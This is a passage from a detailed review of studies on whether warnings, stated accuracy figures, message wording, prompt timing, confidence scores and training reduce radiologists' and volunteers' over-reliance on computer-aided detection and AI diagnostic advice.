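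The inverse fallacy is mistaking the share of cancers that get a positive result for the share of positive results that are cancers. Branch and colleagues found that neither this fallacy nor neglect of prevalence fully explained the radiologists' errors, although prevalence had no significant influence on their estimates. The false-alarm rate influenced their estimates mainly when the system had called the mammogram positive. The experiment can't show how radiologists would respond to a hit rate as low as 33%, because the hit rate was always 95% or 100%.

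These results are a reason to doubt that professional readers would correctly work out a prompt's PPV from a sensitivity figure, particularly if nobody tells them the false-alarm rate. They don't prove that misunderstood statistics lead to wrong recalls, because a radiologist in a clinic looks at the images and doesn't have to state a probability. Among participants without professional training, though, recall decisions followed the probability estimates fairly closely.

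### Overtrust, underuse or caution

Kunar and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure led volunteers to trust CAD too much and accept its boxes against their own judgement, which would explain the increase in false alarms. But it is odd that volunteers would trust CAD too much when given a figure of 33% and not when given one of 83%. Overtrust should also have increased misses with the poorest system, which put no box around eight of the 12 cancers, but misses did not increase.

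They also raise nearly the opposite possibility, that volunteers who learned the system was poor used it too little. Comparison with the group without CAD gives this some support. Volunteers who had the 33% system but did not know the figure raised fewer false alarms than people without CAD, and there were signs of the same with the 67% system. Those who knew the figure raised about as many as people without CAD, and with the 67% system they were close to the no-CAD group on every measure. Learning the figure seems to have removed a benefit of CAD.

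Underuse is also a problematic explanation, because people missed a smaller share of cancers as the system improved, and the drop was almost exactly the same whether or not they knew how accurate it was. If they had been ignoring the boxes, that share should have stayed about the same, so they must still have been using the boxes to find cancers.

A narrower version of the idea fits better. Most healthy images had no box, and volunteers who didn't know the figure may have taken this as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would have kept their false alarms low. Someone who learns that the system marks only a third of cancers has good reason to be more suspicious of images without a box, though they would still look inside the boxes. With the 83% system there would be much less reason to change, and false alarms didn't rise there. Greater suspicion of unmarked images would be a sensible reaction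 to a warning about missing prompts, although the volunteers didn't find more cancers.

The data could help decide between these explanations. The extra false alarms should be on healthy images with a box if the figure caused overtrust, and on healthy images without one if it made people wary of missing prompts. Kunar and colleagues report false alarms only for the two kinds of image together, but their data are online, so anyone could check.

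### Would a different number work better?

In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) compared three ways of describing the same system. They tested 60 university students on a simulated military task. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while searching drone photographs for people, with help from an automatic detector. They could see only one task's display at a time, so checking a photograph meant neglecting the joystick.

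One group learned the share of all cases that the detector got right. Another learned its predictive values, meaning how often it was right when it gave an alert and how often it was right when it gave none. The last group learned its hit rate, meaning how often it gave an alert when there was something to detect, and how often it gave no alert when there was nothing to detect. Every student first practised calculating the numbers they would see.

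The students who learned the hit and correct-silence rates had the lowest total scores. With the more reliable detector, they averaged 11.4 points per trial, compared with 12.2 for each of the other groups. They also trusted the detector's silence least, leaving the photographs unchecked in 60% of silent trials, compared with 91% for students who learned the predictive values. Du and colleagues consider the higher figure more appropriate because 97% of silences were correct. They recommend against presenting hit and correct-silence rates directly, because people have to combine these with the prevalence of threats before they can use them.

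That advice applies to prompts on healthy tissue, where a positive predictive value would give readers the number they need. It is riskier when a prompt is absent. Students given the predictive values did not differ from the others in how accurately they detected threats. They did better overall because they spent less time checking photographs and more time on the joystick. A radiologist has to examine every mammogram anyway, and trusting the software more when it shows no prompt is what made readers miss cancers in the studies of professionals.

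When cancer is rare, the percentage of unmarked images that are healthy also makes a bad system look good. In the experiment by Kunar and colleagues, 97% of the images without a box were healthy even with the system that marked only a third of the cancers. A developer could truthfully quote that figure to reassure readers, but 94% of all the images were healthy, so a reader without CAD could have called any image healthy and been right almost as often. Readers can better judge the danger of a missing prompt if they know how many cancers the system leaves unmarked, and they need a separate figure, how many prompts are wrong, to interpret a prompt.

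Telling students the AI's error or accuracy rate worked better in the first of Vicente and Matute's three tissue-classification experiments, which tested 175 students. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The AI was in fact wrong on ten of the 60 samples. On those ten, students followed the wrong advice 13% of the time if they had read the error rate, 20% if they had read the accuracy rate, and 29% if they had read neither. The groups did equally well when the advice was right.

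Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise errors than accuracy. Their averages are consistent with this, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant. The only significant difference was between the group told the error rate and the group given no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted task. They also cite an experiment by Kim and Song in which people were less willing to accept an AI's recommendations after reading either its accuracy or its error rate than after reading no figure. That experiment found no difference between the two wordings.

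The figure in this experiment was easier to use than the one at Warwick. Every tissue sample came with a recommendation, and the figure was the share of recommendations that were wrong, so students could apply it directly to the advice. It may have worked simply by reminding them to check, because it doesn't seem to have given them a better idea of the error rate. When asked afterwards, students without a figure estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the truth than the estimates of either group that had read one.

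Other research on stated accuracy is mixed. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes experiments on predicting the outcomes of dates, in which people agreed with an AI and changed their minds to match it more often when its stated accuracy was higher. An experiment on loan decisions found no significant effect. The same paper notes that the effect of a stated figure can depend on how accurate the system then appears to be. Readers may find this hard to judge when they seldom learn what they missed.

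### A number and an instruction

In the Warwick results, telling people that CAD was often wrong helped them to reject bad prompts, but telling them exactly how often it found a cancer did not. The content of the messages may explain this difference. The strong warning that Kunar and Watson used included a judgement ("often" incorrect) and an instruction to ignore the boxes, whereas the accuracy message gave a number and left volunteers to work out what to do about it.

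The messages also described different failures. "Often incorrect" referred to the boxes, and volunteers could apply it whenever they saw one. The accuracy figure referred to cancers and gave no information about boxes on healthy images. The two kinds of message can give opposite impressions of the same system. The best system in the 2024 experiment found 83% of cancers, but 83% of its boxes were wrong (the matching figures are a coincidence).

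The comparison groups differed too. The strong warning was compared with a message that told people to use the boxes, whereas the accuracy figure was added to a neutral account of how CAD can fail and compared with that account alone. A fair test would give one group the sensitivity figure, another the share of boxes that are wrong, and a third the strong warning, all with the same system and the same neutral comparison. If giving the share of wrong boxes worked as well as the strong warning, clinics could get the same benefit without telling anyone to ignore a useful aid.

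### Should readers know the figure?

Kunar and colleagues question whether AI always needs to be transparent. Their experiment shows that we can't assume a true and relevant accuracy figure will improve decisions. The figure led to more false alarms and no fewer misses among people using the weaker systems, who most needed a warning.

These results are a weak argument for keeping the figure from radiologists, however. The effects were small, the volunteers were novices, and the harm appeared only with systems that missed at least a third of the cancers. Kunar and colleagues expect clinical systems to be highly accurate. With the 83% system, volunteers had a higher d′ than people without CAD whether or not they knew the figure, so disclosure did them no detectable harm.

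Without a stated figure, readers would also have to guess how many cancers the software misses, since they seldom find out about cancers that both they and the software missed.

Disclosure might also protect radiologists in court. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who, like the AI, had missed a brain bleed. Half sided with the patient, but only a third did when told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. That benefits the radiologist, but not necessarily the patient. Like other predictive values, the false omission rate depends on how common the disease is, so it will be low for almost any system when the disease is rare.

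There is a stronger case for disclosing the figures in a form readers can use. Branch and colleagues suggest that CAD should show the expected probability of cancer for each mammogram and that radiologists should be trained to interpret its output. A simpler option is to give counts for both kinds of error. For the best system in the 2024 experiment, a notice could state that it marks 10 of every 12 cancers and that 48 of every 58 boxes are wrong. No one has yet tested whether radiologists would miss fewer cancers after reading such a notice. The counts would also have to come from a population with the clinic's own prevalence of cancer, because the figure for wrong boxes would be far too optimistic in ordinary screening.

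## Do the wording, form and timing of the system's own messages matter?

The wording, form and timing of the system's messages matter, at least for untrained volunteers, though most changes to a message reduce one kind of error and increase another. Two changes with reasonable support are leaving out explicit all-clear messages and letting readers search an image before they see the prompts.

Warnings and accuracy figures given in advance are the same for every image. A message shown with each image could work better, because it can vary with the system's confidence for that image.

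### Text instead of a box

In *The message matters*, Francesca Patterson and Melina Kunar replaced the red box with a line of text beside the mammogram. A box attracts the eye and covers some tissue, so they used text to see whether people would still over-rely on a prompt that did neither. Some AI systems for breast screening already give a plain recommendation on whether to recall the woman.

The 152 volunteers came from a University of Warwick research panel and had no medical training. Each had to score at least 70% in training before searching 300 mammograms, 30 of which (10%) contained a cancer. The system prompted 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images. Volunteers knew that the prompts were sometimes wrong, but not how often, and they got no feedback on their answers in the main task. Patterson and Kunar tested four versions of the message in four separate experiments.

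| Experiment | Volunteers | Message on prompted images | Message on other images | Average PPV of volunteers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | "Cancer Present" | None | 67.6% |
| 2 | 39 | "Cancer Likely" | None | 61.0% |
| 3 | 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" | 64.6% |
| 4 | 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" | 61.6% |

Both kinds of prompt greatly overstated the chance of cancer. Only 20 of the 110 prompted images (18%) contained a cancer, so "Cancer Present" was false for the other 82%, and 18% is too low to call "likely". The all-clears were much more accurate, since only 10 of the 190 unprompted images (5%) contained a cancer.

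Volunteers raised more false alarms on healthy images with a prompt than on those without one. Neither the wording nor the use of all-clears detectably changed this increase, but misses depended on both.

### A smaller gap without fewer misses

Patterson and Kunar measured over-reliance as the gap in errors between prompted and unprompted images. The gap in misses was smaller with "Cancer Likely" than with "Cancer Present" (p = 0.003), which suggests that hedged wording reduces over-reliance. But volunteers missed the fewest cancers overall in Experiment 1, where "Cancer Present" appeared on prompted images and nothing appeared on the rest, and they didn't raise significantly more false alarms than the other groups.

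These results are compatible because the gap in miss rates can shrink when readers miss more of the prompted cancers. Suppose readers miss 10% of prompted cancers and 20% of unprompted ones. If new wording makes them miss 20% of both, the gap disappears, but they miss more cancers than before.

In Experiment 2, volunteers missed more of the prompted cancers than the unprompted ones, the opposite of what over-reliance would produce. Patterson and Kunar considered whether "Cancer Likely" had led people to second-guess the prompt and dismiss it, but thought this unlikely because the same words did not have that effect in Experiment 4. The images don't explain the reversal either, since all four experiments used the same ones. Experiment 2 supplied half the data on the hedged wording, so some of the apparent benefit of hedging comes from this unexplained result.

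Patterson and Kunar recommend that clinics test the version in Experiment 1. It is a reasonable candidate, but the evidence that it is the best version is inconclusive. Their main analysis found no significant difference in total misses between the definite and hedged wordings (p = 0.19). A separate test found that misses differed among the four versions (p = 0.02), but they do not report comparing the best version with each of the others. With fewer than 40 people in each experiment, one group may have been better at the task. However, d′ was higher with the definite wording (p = 0.03), so people who read it were somewhat better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, not just more willing to report cancer.

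Patterson and Kunar had hoped that a less certain message would make people search more thoroughly, as Kunar and Watson had hoped their advance warning would. One likely problem is that "Cancer Likely" appeared on every prompted image, so volunteers couldn't use it to tell a doubtful prompt from a good one. That made it about as informative as "Cancer Present".

A definite message might also influence users less in a clinic, where cancers are rarer and "Cancer Present" would be false even more often. A radiologist who uses the system for months would notice how unreliable the message is, which a volunteer who sees 300 images without feedback may not.

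None of the four experiments included a group without CAD, so we can't tell whether any version was better than unaided reading, or how much of the difference in misses was due to over-reliance.

### Explicit all-clears

Volunteers missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only prompted images did (p = 0.007). Putting a message on every image also widened the gap in misses between prompted and unprompted cancers (p < 0.001), and this effect was larger than that of the wording.

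The "Cancer Absent" message in Experiment 3 gave volunteers almost no new information, since 5% of the images that carried it contained a cancer, the same proportion as among images shown without a message in Experiment 1. But volunteers were less willing to report a cancer on these images when the message was explicit, and there was no significant drop in false alarms to compensate.

This is a good reason to be wary of systems that label every examination. A low risk rating, which some readers in the EDITH trial will see before they start, is less strongly reassuring than "Cancer Absent". Professional readers may be better at resisting such reassurance, though Gommers thought low scores had probably reassured the radiologists in her study.

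Patterson and Kunar also object to Goldenberg and Peled's proposal that less experienced staff could handle the cases a system clears. They argue that in breast screening, these staff may depend on the system most and would be the most likely to miss a cancer it had not flagged.

### Searching before seeing the prompt

A prompt that appears after a radiologist has finished searching an image can't influence that search. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the FDA requires radiologists to interpret a digital mammogram before looking at CAD's marks and forbids them from disregarding a suspicious finding because CAD didn't mark it.

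Kunar tested this order in her second experiment, in which 20 volunteers each read two sets of 1,000 mammograms. For one set, the boxes appeared with the image. For the other, volunteers answered without the boxes, then saw them and could change their answer.

Volunteers missed 21% of cancers when they searched first and 29% when the boxes appeared immediately, with no significant difference in false alarms. The improvement was clearest for cancers with a box in the wrong place (d = 1.10, BF = 278). Searching first made no significant difference for cancers without a box, and it raised the miss rate for correctly boxed cancers from 6% to 11%.

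Kunar suggests that people who had already answered "absent" tended to stick to that answer and dismiss a correct box. Their second answers took only about half a second on average, so they can't have reconsidered many images carefully. The radiologists in the University of Chicago experiment, who also checked CAD after reading, likewise dismissed most of its correct prompts.

Whether readers should search first therefore depends on how good the system is. In Kunar's experiment, searching first made readers miss about five more of every 100 cancers that CAD marked correctly, but it prevented more than five misses in every 100 of the other cancers. If readers behaved the same way with a better system, searching first would cause more misses than it prevented once the system correctly marked somewhere between 75% and 85% of cancers. This estimate is rough, and the range is wide partly because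 it depends on how Kunar averaged the three kinds of image.

The improvement on wrongly boxed cancers has two possible explanations. People may have found the cancer on the first search, before the box could distract them. Kunar prefers the explanation that they saw the box, assumed CAD had found something they had overlooked, and changed their answer to "present". A clinic would gain much less from a right answer given without seeing the cancer, because the follow-up tests might focus on the wrong spot. Kunar's volunteers did not have to show where the cancer was, so the results can't show which explanation is right. Overall d′ was almost the same in both orders (p = 0.85), which Kunar finds hard to reconcile with the lower miss rate.

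People who search first also see every image twice, and a second look might help even without CAD. Kunar did not test this directly, but participants also looked twice at the cancers without a box, and they did not miss significantly fewer of those. The same uncertainty affects studies of professionals. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents saw AI output after their first reading and changed their BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. No group reread the images without AI, so some of those changes might have happened anyway.

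The little evidence on how timing affects experienced readers is less promising. The radiologists tested by Pesapane and colleagues followed altered AI ratings about equally often whether they saw the ratings before or after making their own decision. AuntMinnieEurope's *Do warning signals boost breast radiologists' performance?* reports a Dutch study in which radiographers, rather than software, told radiologists about suspicious areas before the radiologists began to read. The warnings made no significant difference to how many cancers the radiologists detected.

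### Does expecting a prompt weaken the first search?

Readers may search an image less carefully at first if they know that CAD will check it afterwards. *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 52 people without expertise, who searched synthetic images for microcalcifications, clusters of tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer. Each person searched 100 images with CAD to follow and 100 without CAD.

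When people knew that prompts were coming, they looked at less of the image in their first search. They found more of the clusters that CAD marked and didn't find significantly fewer of the ones it left unmarked (p = 0.38), although the study could have missed a modest drop in the unmarked clusters found.

Kunar considers her results evidence against the safety-net worry because people did better when they searched before seeing the CAD boxes than when they saw the boxes immediately. But the worry is about how people with CAD compare with people who have no CAD. A reader could search less carefully because CAD will follow and still do better than one who sees the boxes from the start.

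### Prompts on request

Another approach is to hide prompts until the reader asks about a particular spot. Drew, Guthrie and Reback tested this in *Worse in real life* (2020), using an artificial version of mammogram reading. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, University of Utah students searched for a perfect T among Ls and imperfect Ts. In the first experiment, 30 students searched with and without ordinary CAD marks. They were much less likely to find a T that CAD had failed to mark, particularly when only one image in ten contained a T.

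In the second experiment, 31 other students saw the system's output in a text box, but only after selecting a region. CAD's misses no longer affected their performance. They also did slightly better with CAD than without it when Ts were rare, though not when half the images had one.

Drew and colleagues suspect that people who expect CAD to mark most targets demand more evidence before they report anything unmarked. If no marks are visible during the search, readers can't be reassured by the lack of a mark on a particular area. This explanation fits an earlier finding by Drew's group, quoted in Godt's *Missing the mark*, that people clearly missed more unmarked targets only when CAD's main job was detection rather than helping to diagnose what the reader had found.

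Kunar's first experiment was less encouraging. Volunteers gave a first answer and could then choose to see the boxes, which they did on only 34% of images. They weren't significantly more likely to ask for the boxes when a cancer was present. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, but their false-alarm rate was lower, at 17% compared with 30%.

The two studies differ in ways that might explain this. Drew's students earned points for good results, which probably encouraged them to use CAD more often. Drew's group compared prompts on request with no CAD, whereas Kunar compared them with automatic boxes. Some of Kunar's volunteers were also rushing, which made them unlikely to request prompts. She removed one who had answered most images in under a fifth of a second, and discarded 14% of the others' responses as too fast or too slow.

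Trained readers may be more diligent than untrained ones, though Kunar notes that the trained readers tested by Hupse and colleagues also made limited use of prompts on request. Hupse and colleagues still found that these readers detected masses better with prompts on request than with automatic prompts. Kunar points out that cancers were common in that study and that readers saw some of the mammograms more than once.

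Prompts shown only on request can do little for cancers that readers overlook, however motivated they are, because nobody asks about a spot they haven't noticed.

### Marks that show how sure the system is

A graded mark varies with the strength of the system's suspicion, so it could show readers which prompts to doubt. In a paper published online in 2016, Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe used outlines whose colour showed the probability that an item was a target. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, report that people without expertise found more targets with these outlines than with ordinary all-or-nothing marks. The targets were clusters of dots in a particular colour, so the task was very different from reading a mammogram.

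Older commercial CAD systems varied the size of their prompts. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, eight British screening readers saw larger prompts where the software found stronger signs of cancer. Each reader had already trained with CAD for two months.

| Largest prompt | Healthy women recalled | Women with a correctly prompted cancer recalled |
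|---|---|---|
| Mass, small | 5% (14 of 275) | 71% (17 of 24) |
| Mass, large | 10% (19 of 197) | 94% (49 of 52) |
| Calcifications only, small | 3% (2 of 72) | 79% (11 of 14) |
| Calcifications only, large | 45% (5 of 11) | 68% (13 of 19) |

Readers were more likely to recall women when the prompts were large, except when the prompt correctly marked calcifications alone. A useful graded mark should have this effect, but readers also recalled more healthy women. The study can't separate the effect of a prompt's size, or of its presence, from the effect of how suspicious the tissue looked.

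*Suspicious minds* better tests whether people follow the number. Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman ran two experiments with just over 40 people in each, again using microcalcifications in synthetic images. When participants clicked on a suspicious spot, any available prompt appeared with a confidence value from 1 to 100 and a colour from yellow to red. The higher the value, the more likely participants were to mark the spot as a cluster, whether the prompt was correct or wrong.

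The confidence values did not help participants find more clusters. Participants located 65.7% with CAD and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit. A correct prompt's value reflected how many people had found that cluster unaided in an earlier study, and Du-Crow and colleagues gave the wrong prompts random values from the same distribution. A prompt with a value of 90 was therefore no more likely to be right than one with a value of 40. The experiment shows that people defer to a confidence score even when it doesn't help them tell correct prompts from wrong ones.

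Participants also accepted about 68% of the wrong prompts they called up, compared with only 14% in an earlier experiment where prompts appeared automatically after the first search. The rate may have been higher because participants asked only about spots they already found suspicious, so the prompt seemed to confirm their suspicion. But they called up far fewer wrong prompts than people had looked at in the earlier experiment, which kept the total number of false alarms down.

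The second experiment added a score from 1 to 10 for the whole image. Of the 34 images that scored 10, 28 contained a cluster, compared with one in seven of those scoring 7 or less. People spent more time on images with high scores, and on those scoring above 7 they wrongly marked healthy spots at least a third more often than without the score. Yet they did not find significantly more clusters, even on images that scored 10. A high score indicates that an image probably contains a cluster but not where it is, so people may search longer and eventually mark the wrong spot.

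The text messages tested by Patterson and Kunar have the same limitation, so some of their volunteers' detections may have been only agreement with the message. Such agreement probably doesn't explain the advantage of "Cancer Present" over "Cancer Likely", because it should also have led to more false alarms with the definite wording, and it didn't.

### Recent tests of confidence scores

Few recent studies seem to have tested whether confidence scores help radiologists catch more of the AI's errors. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) comes fairly close. Participants made breast cancer diagnoses with advice from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. When the AI displayed low confidence, they agreed with it less and took longer to decide, as they should after a warning. High confidence did not significantly increase agreement, but it was associated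 with a small drop in diagnostic performance (p = 0.02), possibly because people checked the AI's advice less carefully.

Lower agreement is useful only if uncertainty tends to be higher when the AI is wrong, and a score labelled "confidence" doesn't guarantee that. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants diagnosed joint X-rays, then saw the AI's diagnosis, a numerical confidence score and a heatmap before giving a final answer. The score was not the probability that the AI's diagnosis was correct, although many people would read it that way.

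Other recent work does not answer the main question. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* describes a pilot study in which three radiologists read chest X-rays with simulated CAD, but its main analysis covers only correct prompts. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) recommends confidence measures as a possible protection for young pathologists, who seem most prone to over-reliance. It also calls for a long-term study of how these measures affect their training.

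Even an accurate score would do little about missing prompts, because a cancer that the system leaves unmarked gets no score. Developers could lower the threshold for marking, which would add low-scoring marks to some of those cancers and to a good deal more healthy tissue. Readers might then miss a cancer by dismissing its mark because of the low score. The readers tested by Taib and colleagues may have dismissed a spot in a healthy woman for the same reason.

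## Do warnings change what clinicians decide?

No trial has shown that a general warning about AI changes what clinicians decide, though the few trials so far could easily have missed a modest effect. Physicians did make better diagnoses in a trial where each piece of AI advice came with a rating that helped them spot doubtful advice. Only one experiment with radiologists comes close to the comparison that Kunar and Watson made with volunteers.

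### A film about the pitfalls of AI

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues recruited 92 radiologists, about two-thirds of them from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each radiologist examined 15 mammograms online and gave each breast a BI-RADS category from 1 to 5, making 30 decisions per person and 2,760 in total. They could click a button to see a category suggested by what they believed was a real AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made eight of the 30 wrong. Six of these were off by one category and two were off by two; half were too high and half too low.

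Radiologists were randomly assigned to one of seven groups. Three groups took part in a study of explanations such as heatmaps. The other four had all the explanations available but differed in what they watched before they started. One group watched a film about what AI can do for medical diagnosis, another watched one about its pitfalls and limitations, a third watched one covering both, and the fourth watched no film. In the films, experts in medical AI and imaging informatics presented facts about AI in medicine.

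The radiologists opened the AI's suggestion on 84% of the mammograms. Across all seven groups, they chose the right category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Some of that gap may be due to harder images, because the wrong suggestions were for different breasts than the right ones, as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The films made no significant difference to the radiologists' errors.

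### What the experiment could have detected

This result is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the 2,760 decisions came from only 92 people in seven groups, an average of about 13 per group. The main text includes neither the size of each group nor a power calculation. If the groups were roughly equal, a comparison of two of them would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect as large as the apparent fall in misses at Warwick (d = 0.69).

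The measure of error may also have hidden an effect. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues reported average errors of 0.06 and 0.05 categories for radiologists with more and less experience of AI. The radiologists chose the wrong category 36% of the time, so these averages can be that small only if ratings that were too high cancelled out ratings that were too low. If the researchers compared the films in the same way, they could hardly have found a benefit. The wrong suggestions were split evenly between too high and too low, so a film that made radiologists reject more of them would have reduced errors in both directions and left the average close to zero.

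Other results avoid this problem. In 54% of the ratings that were too low, the radiologist had opened an AI suggestion that was also too low, and this happened about equally often in all seven groups. A suggestion that is too low reassures a radiologist much as a missing prompt does, so the negative film probably gave little protection against false reassurance. The film doesn't seem to have discouraged radiologists from opening the suggestions either. Correct decisions made without the AI were relatively rare in the group that saw the negative film (6%) and more common in the group that saw both sides (25%), but the groups were so small that the habits of two or three people could produce this difference.

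Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also looked for signs of excessive distrust. They found that radiologists who had not seen the positive film made 96% of the decisions to reject a correct suggestion for a lower category. But six of the seven groups had not seen it, so if the groups were equal in size and the film had no effect, we would still expect about 86%.

### How the film compares with the Warwick warnings

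| | Mild warning to volunteers | Strong warning to volunteers | Negative film for radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it told readers | The boxes could cause a miss if used incorrectly | The boxes were often incorrect | AI for medical diagnosis has pitfalls and limitations |
| What it was about | The system in use | The system in use | AI tools in general |
| Instruction | None | Ignore the boxes | None reported |
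| Comparison | A message about benefits | A message about benefits and an instruction to use the boxes | No film, a positive film, or a film with both sides |

The film's content is closest to that of the mild warning, which also made no detectable difference. Experts describing the failings of AI may be more persuasive than a sentence in red type, but the film didn't tell radiologists that the suggestions they were about to see were often wrong, so they could believe everything in it and still assume that this particular system was a good one.

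Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that a general attitude influenced the radiologists much less than the images, heatmaps and suggestions in front of them. That seems likely, because the AI gives a specific answer to a radiologist choosing between category 3 and category 4, while the film gives only a reason to be careful. The experiment is therefore some reason to doubt that general warnings work. It doesn't show whether a message as blunt as the strong warning would work on radiologists, and nobody seems to have tested that.

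### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Kıyak and colleagues showed medical students the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." alongside the advice. The notice had no detectable effect on how often students changed their diagnosis.

Kıyak and colleagues think the students trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust further. They calculated a "weight of advice", a measure of how far people move towards an adviser's opinion, of 0.15, compared with an average of 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis. The comparison is rough because studies of advice often let people move an estimate part of the way, whereas these students could only keep their diagnosis or switch to the other. The radiologists tested by Pesapane and colleagues followed about a third of the altered ratings, roughly twice the rate at which these students switched, so a warning could help them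 more.

The notice may have had a small effect on how students thought about the advice. Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it (p = 0.059). Even if that difference is real, these students had already rejected the advice, so the extra thought didn't change any diagnoses.

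### Notices that people see every day

Research outside medicine is not much more encouraging. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of people using AI for tasks such as shopping, answering questions and looking up medical information. They found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied.

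Blanchard and colleagues separate three things a warning might change: whether people suspect an answer, check it, or act on it. In one experiment they describe, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation. Similarly, a warned mammogram reader could become suspicious of the software but search no more carefully.

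More specific information seems to help more. Cabrera and colleagues found that people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail were better at catching its errors in three kinds of task. For mammography, an equivalent message might name the kinds of cancer that the software often leaves unmarked, so readers would at least know what to look for.

Warnings might also lose their effect with repetition, or make a system seem candid and therefore more trustworthy. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, explored both ideas in a survey of 52 people, who gave 378 ratings of short paragraphs about finance, health and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people felt it had influenced them.

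One participant said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence. People can therefore read a warning as a sign of honesty, but one comment doesn't show how often they do, and the survey did not show that disclaimers raised trust on average.

The evidence that people had stopped noticing the disclaimers is weaker still. Todkar points out that people rated the top banner's influence at 3.11 out of 5 for the paragraphs about AI, slightly below the 3.12 for paragraphs with no disclaimer. That difference is too small to matter, and people oddly reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer that wasn't there. The survey also collected opinions rather than decisions and did not follow anyone over time. Habituation remains a reasonable worry, since a radiologist could see the same notice thousands of times a year, but none of these experiments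 lasted long enough to measure it.

### Training doctors to expect errors

Unlike a notice, training can explain how a system fails and give people practice in spotting those failures. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

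Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the original ones scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases had errors in their recommendations, so if scores on the other cases were unaffected, the drop on those with errors was about twice as large. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, notes that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, though it was optional.

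Training evidently didn't fully protect the physicians from over-reliance, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every participant had received it. The 14-point difference could also overstate the harm from following bad advice, because the comparison group had good advice, which may have raised their scores above what they would have achieved unaided.

Two other studies included training but were not designed to test its effect. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI before working on a case with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose after they used the chatbot, but the pilot gave everyone the lecture, so it can't show what the lecture contributed.

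The other study used training much closer to what a radiologist would need. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 British screening readers watched a ten-minute video about an AI tool and then went through 100 cases. For each case, they saw the AI's decision, whether the woman had cancer and, if she did, where it was. Readers could learn what the tool tends to miss from such a set, if the set contained enough of the AI's errors. But all 22 took the same training to prepare for the main study.

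AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane and colleagues want radiologists to receive structured training in common AI failures and to discuss cases where human and AI disagreed. The proposal is sensible, but no trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned radiologists to study examples of AI failure or not.

### Ratings of particular advice

The clearest improvement came from the trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Physicians did 7.6 points better when they saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. These physicians had already received AI training, which suggests that the training had left room for improvement.

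Three language models from different families rated the advice. The researchers averaged the ratings and showed each physician the result as a number and a traffic light.

The method may work less well on real mistakes. The researchers planted the errors, and a model that hadn't produced them may have found them easy to spot. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar material could make the same one and give it a green light. In a similar system for mammography, the second program could miss the same cancer as the first, and the reader would then have the reassurance that neither program had flagged anything.

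Clinicians can judge each piece of advice for themselves if they have something to check it against, but that check can mislead them too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then read an AI system's answer, judge whether its sources supported it, and answer again. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They kept their own answer in 31 (65%) of the 48 decisions where they had been right and the AI was wrong.

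Most of the failures occurred when physicians thought a source supported the AI. They kept their correct answer in only 8 of those 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source did. They may have judged the sources more generously when they were already inclined to agree with the AI, so the sources might not have caused the whole difference. But the pattern suggests that telling clinicians to check the AI's advice has a limit, because they can check carefully and still go wrong if the evidence seems to support the error.

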